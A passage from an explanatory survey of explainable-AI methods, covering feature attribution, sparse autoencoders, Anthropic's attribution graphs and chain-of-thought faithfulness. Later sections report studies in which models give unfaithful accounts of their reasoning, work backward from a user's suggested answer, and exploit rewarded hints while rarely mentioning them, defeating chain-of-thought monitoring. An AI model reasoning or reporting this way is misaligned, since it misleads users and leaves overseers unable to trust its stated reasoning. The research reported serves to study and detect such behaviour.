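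The baseline matters here too. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. Because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts.

The method has nevertheless helped engineers find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts how molecules behave and found identical attributions for atoms with different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

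### Counterfactual explanations

In Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the main example of a counterfactual explanation concerns a borrower who earns £30,000 and learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. The ideal explanation is the altered input x′ that minimises:

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d measures the size of the change and y′ is the output of interest.

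The applicant who scored 10 would have scored 0 if she had had a low income or if she had had arrears, and these two changes are equally small. A counterfactual explanation gives one or both of them and needs no baseline. It also shows directly that her higher income and lack of arrears were each necessary for the score of 10, which assigning five points to each does not.

The difference matters more to an applicant who has both a low income and arrears, and so scores 0. With a successful applicant as the baseline, each of these features has a Shapley value of −5. She might conclude that clearing her arrears alone would add 5 points to her score, but it would add none. The counterfactual explanation correctly shows that she would need to change both features.

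Checking a counterfactual is easy, but choosing which true one to report is harder. Whether £15,000 of extra income is a smaller change than clearing one debt depends on the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open and recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what those people can change. One change may require another, as when a person needs a new career to earn more, so they suggest calculating the effect of such changes jointly.

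A counterfactual describes how a model's output depends on its inputs, and the same dependence need not hold in the world. If a lender's model favours people born under a certain star sign, a correct counterfactual can include star sign even if it has no effect on repayment. Wachter and colleagues see an advantage in describing only the model's dependence, because a company can then explain a decision without disclosing its algorithm, and customers don't need to understand the algorithm to use the explanation.

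### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people apply several attribution methods to the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Almost all considered the raw numbers from different methods incomparable, so they checked whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order, and whether each feature counted for or against the outcome.

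The researchers turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six methods. These were LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. The results varied greatly with the data:

- **Tables:** for a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.
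- **Text:** for a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the 11 top-ranked words.
- **Images:** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. A simple linear model suggests why. Suppose a score is 2 × income + 1 × savings, and an applicant has an average income but savings three units above average. The gradient is 2 for income and 1 for savings. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the average, which gives 0 for income and 3 for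 savings. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, but neither is wrong, because the gradient measures the effect of a further change, while SHAP measures how far each of the applicant's values moves the score from its average.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When participants thought the two explanations conflicted, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was one of the options, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition. A participant who expects a fair model might therefore reject an explanation that correctly shows that the model uses race.

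Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how well the explanations matched the model. The widely quoted figure that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore means 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes to train models so that attribution methods agree about them, and lets engineers choose how much agreement they want. This would reduce confusion, but several methods can agree and still mislead. The training also changes the model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

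Attributions also vary between models trained for the same task. *Signal or noise?* tested networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training were all accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged 0.52. The maps may still all be right, because the networks could belong to one Rashomon set but rely on different parts of the electrocardiogram.

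### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) examines whether people can use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise her score, or a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

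Suppose two models score applicants on income alone. Both give a score of 0 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 10 at an applicant's income of £50,000. In model A, the score rises steadily with income. In model B, it climbs to 12 at £45,000 and then falls, passing 10 at £50,000. Any complete method attributes 10 to income in both models, because that is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Yet a small pay rise would increase her score under model A and reduce it under model B.

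The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes the following:

- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes values outside the range being asked about.
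- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in either of the ways in question near the applicant and to bend freely elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Under these assumptions, consider any test that uses only a feature's attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as a rising score and a falling one. Its specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the score rises, and its sensitivity is the chance when the score falls, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that:

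specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each and so reaches the same limit.

The proof uses models like the generalized additive models described earlier, with one curve for each feature. Completeness and linearity together imply that a feature's attribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value, relative to the baseline. But the applicant is asking about the slope at that point. A flexible model's curve can have any slope there and still bend elsewhere to produce any attribution, so the attribution gives no information about the slope.

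This result concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce such models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that even for a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

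The theorem doesn't cover some cases. If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour correctly. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable, because it measures the slope directly. One can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. An applicant who wonders about a £5,000 pay rise can have the bank rerun her application with the higher income. Broader questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which small changes to a group of 10 features noticeably affect the output, with no false alarms.

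The theorem does not cover the two-condition loan score either, because each of its features has only two values, but a similar ambiguity remains. A model that gives 5 points for each condition separately has the same Shapley values from the low-income baseline, 5 and 5. If the applicant lost her high income, her score would fall by 5 points under that model and by all 10 under the original.

### Whether the methods answer different questions

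Defenders of attribution methods can reply that many of these conflicts are only apparent, because each method answers a different question, and the loan example supports this reply.

| Method | Question | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, low-income baseline with arrears | How should the two features share the 10 points that separate her from someone who fails both conditions? | 5 each |
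| Shapley values, high-income baseline with arrears | How should they share the 10 points that separate her from a well-paid person with arrears? | Income 0, arrears 10 |
| SHAP, average customer | How far did each feature move her score from the average of 2.5? | 3.75 each |
| LIME | Which linear formula best fits the scores of similar applicants? | Between 5 and 10 each, depending on σ |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would cost her the points? | Losing either condition |

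Every answer in the table is correct. On this view, the theorem shows only that people should not use SHAP to predict the effect of a change, just as they should not use a thermometer to measure humidity. Bilodeau and colleagues largely agree, since they advise people to define the task first, then choose a method that addresses it directly.

Some complaints about attributions also come from confusing questions about the model with questions about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a bank's income figures contain errors and a separate column records the size of each error. The column does not predict repayment on its own, but a good model uses it to correct the income figures. An attribution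 that gives the column weight therefore describes the model correctly, and misleads only readers who take it to mean that the column itself predicts repayment.

The defence is much weaker as an account of how people use these methods. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' study mostly chose between explanations by reputation or intuition, and few people would think to ask for an average over all orders of switching features. A user who sees a score of 5 for income will naturally read it as a general measure of importance. The defence also does not cover disagreement caused by arbitrary settings or too few samples. And if every choice of baseline yields a correct answer, a lender can pick the one that makes its model look best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting attributions, which could make such choices visible. Someone would still have to test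 whether the numbers match the model's behaviour on the chosen question.

### Attribution for large language models

Large language models make these problems harder. A prompt of only 20 words has more than a million subsets, and exact Shapley values would require running the model on each. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values with a baseline to language models that read financial text, lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. It also reports that the values satisfy axioms inspired by knowledge of finance, and recommends using the values to compare features within and between models. Because the study itself proposed those axioms, satisfying them shows that the method behaves as its designers wanted, but not that it answers a risk manager's questions.

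Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Shapley's guarantees assume that each set of features has one fixed output. If the software generates a new answer every time it needs a value for the same set, the contributions may no longer add up. Reusing the first answer makes them add up again, but the explanation then depends on one random draw. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines several ways of applying Shapley values to language models that support decisions. It shows which guarantees hold for each, and finds that users have to trade speed against both the guarantees and agreement with the exact values.

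Using larger units as the features reduces the computation needed. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with the help of added instructions, and divides those instructions into five components. Five components have only 32 combinations, so the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values. They also found 183 cases in which a component helped more when others were already present, much as having no arrears helps in the loan example only when income is high. Adding whichever component helps most at each step is therefore an unreliable way to build an agent, and a single number per component does not show why.

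Other researchers apply attribution to features inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input to score features that a sparse autoencoder has found in a language model. The task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The researchers compare the scores with the effect of switching a feature off or strengthening it. Existing labels for such features usually come from the texts that activate them most, and the researchers point out that this does not establish how the features affect the output.

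## Explaining a language model from its internals and its own words

A language model can be explained in two ways that a loan model cannot. Researchers can trace the concepts that appear inside it as it works, and anyone can ask it to write out its reasoning. Both explanations leave a lot out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic's tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When models write out their reasoning, they often omit something that changed their answer.

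### What scores for input words leave out

Suppose a model completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A feature attribution might give high scores to "capital", "state" and "Dallas". These scores could not show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised a sentence that links Dallas with Austin. Both routes depend on the same words. Only the first includes the step through Texas, which can't get a score because it isn't in the input.

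Attribution is even less informative when a model writes a long solution before it answers. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution for the final answer may point to the line above, where the model had already written the answer. To trace the answer back to the original question, someone would have to explain thousands of tokens in turn, and would still miss any steps the model did not write down.

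Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for steps the model doesn't write out. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call a major challenge in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Researchers think neurons respond this way partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

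### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. Its input x is the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at one layer and one token. It has two parts, given here as in Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*:

Encoder: z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature. Here "feature" means a pattern inside the model, not an input such as income. The function σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero, so only a few features stay active. In the decoder, each feature has its own direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's entry in z and adds up the results to get x̂, a copy of x. W_enc, W_dec, b_enc, b_dec and the thresholds are numbers that training adjusts to minimise:

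‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activity and its copy. In the second term, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each.

In a simple example, a model's activity at some point consists of two numbers, and an autoencoder has three features. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) equals 3 × A + 4 × B and also equals 5 × C, so both combinations reproduce it exactly. With λ = 1, the loss is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so training favours an encoder that activates only C.

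If the model really had combined two concepts, A and B, that report would be wrong, and the training score would not reveal the error. Researchers can't normally check for this mistake because they don't know a language model's true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activity may have a different structure from the artificial data, so the figure doesn't directly apply to language models, but it confirms that an autoencoder can do well on its training objective and still miss most of the features.

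Real autoencoders are far larger than the example. Jørgensen and Hansen used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemma 2 models. Each had about 131,000 features, of which roughly ten were active at a time.

### How features get their names

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it and look for what the passages have in common. A feature that responds to "digital" in various spellings is easy to name, as is one that makes the model more likely to produce a particular word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and to name them researchers may also have to look at the other features connected to them.

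A large autoencoder has too many features for people to label, so another language model usually labels them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) generally found human labels more reliable. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) complain in *AxBench* that automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

A label based on example passages describes when a feature is active, which may differ from how it affects the model's output. Researchers can test the effect by steering, or changing the feature's value while the model writes. If they raise a feature labelled "baseball" and the model starts to bring up baseball, they have causal evidence for the label. Because the decoder copies the model's activity imperfectly, they usually add the reconstruction error back in, so that only the change to the feature alters that activity.

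### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace how one active feature leads to another, which a list of active features doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Haiku is an ordinary dense model, unlike OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which engineers trained to have simple circuits.

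The method relies on a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder copies the activity at one point. A transcoder reads the activity that enters a layer and predicts what the layer's neurons will output, so its features can stand in for the neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. To explain one output, the researchers follow these steps:

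1. Run the prompt through the model and record its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. Hold these patterns fixed.
2. Replace the neurons with transcoder features, and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
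5. Group related features by hand and label the groups.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution in step 3 is:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the source feature and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 1.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the target's input. With attention held fixed, these contributions add up exactly to that input.

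For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both the two-step route and the shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

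The team found a similar unwritten step in a medical example. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn against relying on such tools in place of doctors.

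These graphs are partial explanations even when they work. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but it can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Error nodes have no interpretation. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the version without error nodes predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

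Some interventions also provide stronger evidence than others. The way the researchers apply a change guarantees some of its effects on nearby features, so they give most weight to changes in the final output. Even when a graph predicts those changes correctly, a different graph might have predicted the same ones. The published examples are successes that the team selected, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample.

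### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The graph shows two main calculations running in parallel. One approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two calculations give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

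When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same because the approximate calculation was mostly intact, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

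The lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's publication year is its volume number plus 1959, so the answer was 1995, and the feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the 9 + 9 feature, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence than the original sum, because nobody would guess from the text of a citation that the model was adding.

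Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. A graph for this longer conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before, and the researchers found no sign of the method Haiku had described. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights until its answers were right.

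The reply is plausible but unfaithful. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add and gives 95, so checking the answer or the arithmetic could not have revealed that the model calculated it differently. The graph leaves out much of what the model did but, unlike the reply, it predicts what happens when someone interferes with the calculation.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders as tools

A few good case studies don't show that features are useful in general. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting whether a text contains a concept and at steering a model to write about it. They tested 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models, and took the concepts from the autoencoders' published labels.

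They scored detection by AUC, as Caruana and colleagues did for the pneumonia models, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response up to 2 points for including the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 2 for reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
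|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

Difference in means averages the model's activity over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. A linear probe learns a weighted sum of the model's activity that best separates the two groups. Both methods need labelled examples, and AxBench supplied 144 for each concept. The sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels.

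Much of the autoencoders' poor detection score came from their features' labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words did almost as well, at 0.914. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, so bad labels can't be the whole problem there. Linear probes detected concepts very well but steered worse than autoencoders.

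Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's disappointing test of classifiers, mentioned earlier, in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns that a linear probe might pick up, since a probe can use all of the model's activity. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

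Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when the team trained them on the autoencoder's copy of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the copy had lost information about harmful intent.

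The features were more useful for finding faults in the data. They revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. The team still decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), presented at ICML, reached a similar conclusion about classifiers. Autoencoders sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results, and simpler methods could also find faults in data.

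### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier limited to a few concepts may not do better on unfamiliar data. He would accept a test in which people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, because that would make use of what the features mean.

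Marks gave the example of a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. An engineer who has no training data that separates gender from occupation can't easily train the bias away, but can look for features about gender and switch them off. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words worked well here, so the task was easier than he had thought.

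A member of the DeepMind team replied that the classifier results were only one reason for the decision. Several other applications had failed, and the successes seemed niche or contrived. People also want to detect harmful requests, and such a large gap suggests that the autoencoder did not find the right concept.

Another commenter suggested that the gap might exist because the model has its own concept, slightly different from what people mean by harmful intent. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would do worse on human labels but could better predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. This argument is persuasive if the goal is to understand the model, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a filter for harmful requests. Nobody in the discussion had tested the explanation.

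In response to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with users' post tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, instead of using the published labels. For each forum, they steered a Gemma 2 model with the 50 best matches. On several forums the scores were about as good as AxBench's result for LoRA, but prompting still did better.

This shows that some features have the effects their labels describe, and that AxBench's published labels made autoencoders look worse than they are. It doesn't show that someone can pick any concept and find a feature that steers towards it, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best-matching features, whereas Wu and colleagues drew their concepts at random. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and recommend it more for checking what a feature means than for use in products.

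### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't need a separate labelling step. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here records how much each output would change if each part of the model's internal activity changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to write them.

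The researchers call this collection of concepts the J-space. They report that the model can describe the J-space's contents when asked, hold them deliberately, and use them for intermediate steps in silent reasoning. Most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity that is available for speech and deliberate thought while the rest stays automatic.

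The lens could reveal an intermediate conclusion, such as Texas in the Dallas example, without anyone having to interpret a numbered feature. It is less suited to processes that the model can't put into words. Haiku's approximate sum may be one of these processes. That would explain why the model described a different method, but the addition experiments did not test this.

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with the researchers, who changed the paper partly in response. Their commentary is therefore closer to a peer review than to a replication. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research doesn't show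 whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Chain of thought as an explanation

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is easier to read than any graph and requires no extra computation when the model writes it anyway. It is also more likely to be faithful than Haiku's account of its addition, which came after the answer and so could not have influenced it. When a model writes its reasoning first, it can use each line to produce the next.

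A model may not use the reasoning it writes, or write down all the reasoning it uses. Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in Haiku. When one problem required the square root of 0.64, a graph of the model's internal computation showed it taking the square root of 64, as its chain implied. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and it has no way to calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5.

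When Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer the user suggested, the chain for the cosine problem consistently ended at the new answer, while the square root stayed at 8. This confirmed the difference between the two cases without using the graph. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and an unfaithful chain would be harder to spot without knowing where to look.

Most tests of chains of thought rely only on text. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains short, inserted mistakes and reworded them. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The same year, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts and found that models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews this work and notes Parcalabescu and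 Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not what happens inside it.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the cue test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favours the answer and a file that appears to contain the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

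Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude to get correct answers on harder problems made its chains of thought more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, closer to a real safety problem, the researchers trained models in six environments that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six environments, they mentioned it in their chains of thought in fewer than 2% of cases, so someone reading the chains to check for cheating would almost always have missed it.

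These rates cover only questions where a hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three-quarters of all chains of thought are false. A model can also copy an answer from a hint without any written working. The chain should reveal more when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended chains of thought on this ground in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). But this defence is weakest for the simple influences that the hints imitate, such as a user's stated opinion.

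Chains of thought can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a preference for saying "yes" could explain both answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models did better than other models on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

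Research in 2026 has extended these tests to more models. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites an earlier comparison that found them much more faithful than ordinary models, but notes that the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. The study also cites evidence that a model's thinking before its answer may be more faithful than the answer users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in models with public weights. The difference matters because many products show users only the final answer or a summary.

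*Lie to Me* also discusses monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought can be entirely accurate and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor. Monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a good result for one developer's model is weak evidence about another's. It can also get worse over time, and OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026.

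## Theories of what makes something an explanation

A bank that uses a neural network to refuse a loan could give the applicant the rule it applied, a change that would have reversed the decision, a diagram of the network's internal steps, or a score for how much each fact about her counted. Philosophers of science have a theory of explanation that corresponds to each of these. They have also long debated false but useful simplifications, which bears on whether anyone can explain a black-box model with a simpler one.

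### Derivation from laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give as an example the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. The statement that all members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald may be just as true, but it describes a coincidence, so it doesn't explain why any of them was bald.

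A rule list yields explanations of this form. For example, the model rejects everyone who has recently missed a payment, this applicant recently missed one, and so the model rejects her. The rule does not hold by coincidence, because the model would apply it to any other applicant.

The best-known objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's criterion concerns a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole on flat ground casts a 10-metre shadow. Someone who knows the pole's height, the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines can deduce the shadow's length, and this deduction explains why the shadow is that long. They can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but this does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Both deductions meet the criterion, so it is too weak.

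If a bank sends a red letter to every loan applicant it refuses and to nobody else, anyone can deduce a refusal from the letter, but the letter does not explain the refusal, since it did not cause it. Rudin's hypothetical explanation of a re-arrest model has a similar fault, because it derives the predictions from race, which the model does not use.

### Interventions

James Woodward handles the flagpole case by asking what would happen if someone changed the pole or the shadow. On his theory, as summarized in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022), X causes Y if a surgical change to X, with other variables held fixed, changes Y across a variety of circumstances. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole.

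Such experiments are hard in economics but easy with software. The bank can delete the missed payment from the application and run it again to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Tearing up the red letter would not change the decision. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such an experiment.

Philosophers often object that the definition is circular, because a surgical change is one that affects Y only through X, and "affects" is already a causal word. Woodward accepts this, since he wants to clarify causal claims, not define them in non-causal terms. A more practical problem for the loan applicant is that the theory allows too many answers. Changing the bank's cut-off score, the past customers in the training data or any of thousands of parameters could also have changed the decision, and Woodward's criterion does not determine which of these she should hear about.

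### Parts and operations

Philosophers known as mechanists, including William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, hold that explaining something means describing the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the result. Biologists explain blood circulation this way when they describe the heart's chambers, valves and contractions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to give a step-by-step causal chain through real entities inside the model.

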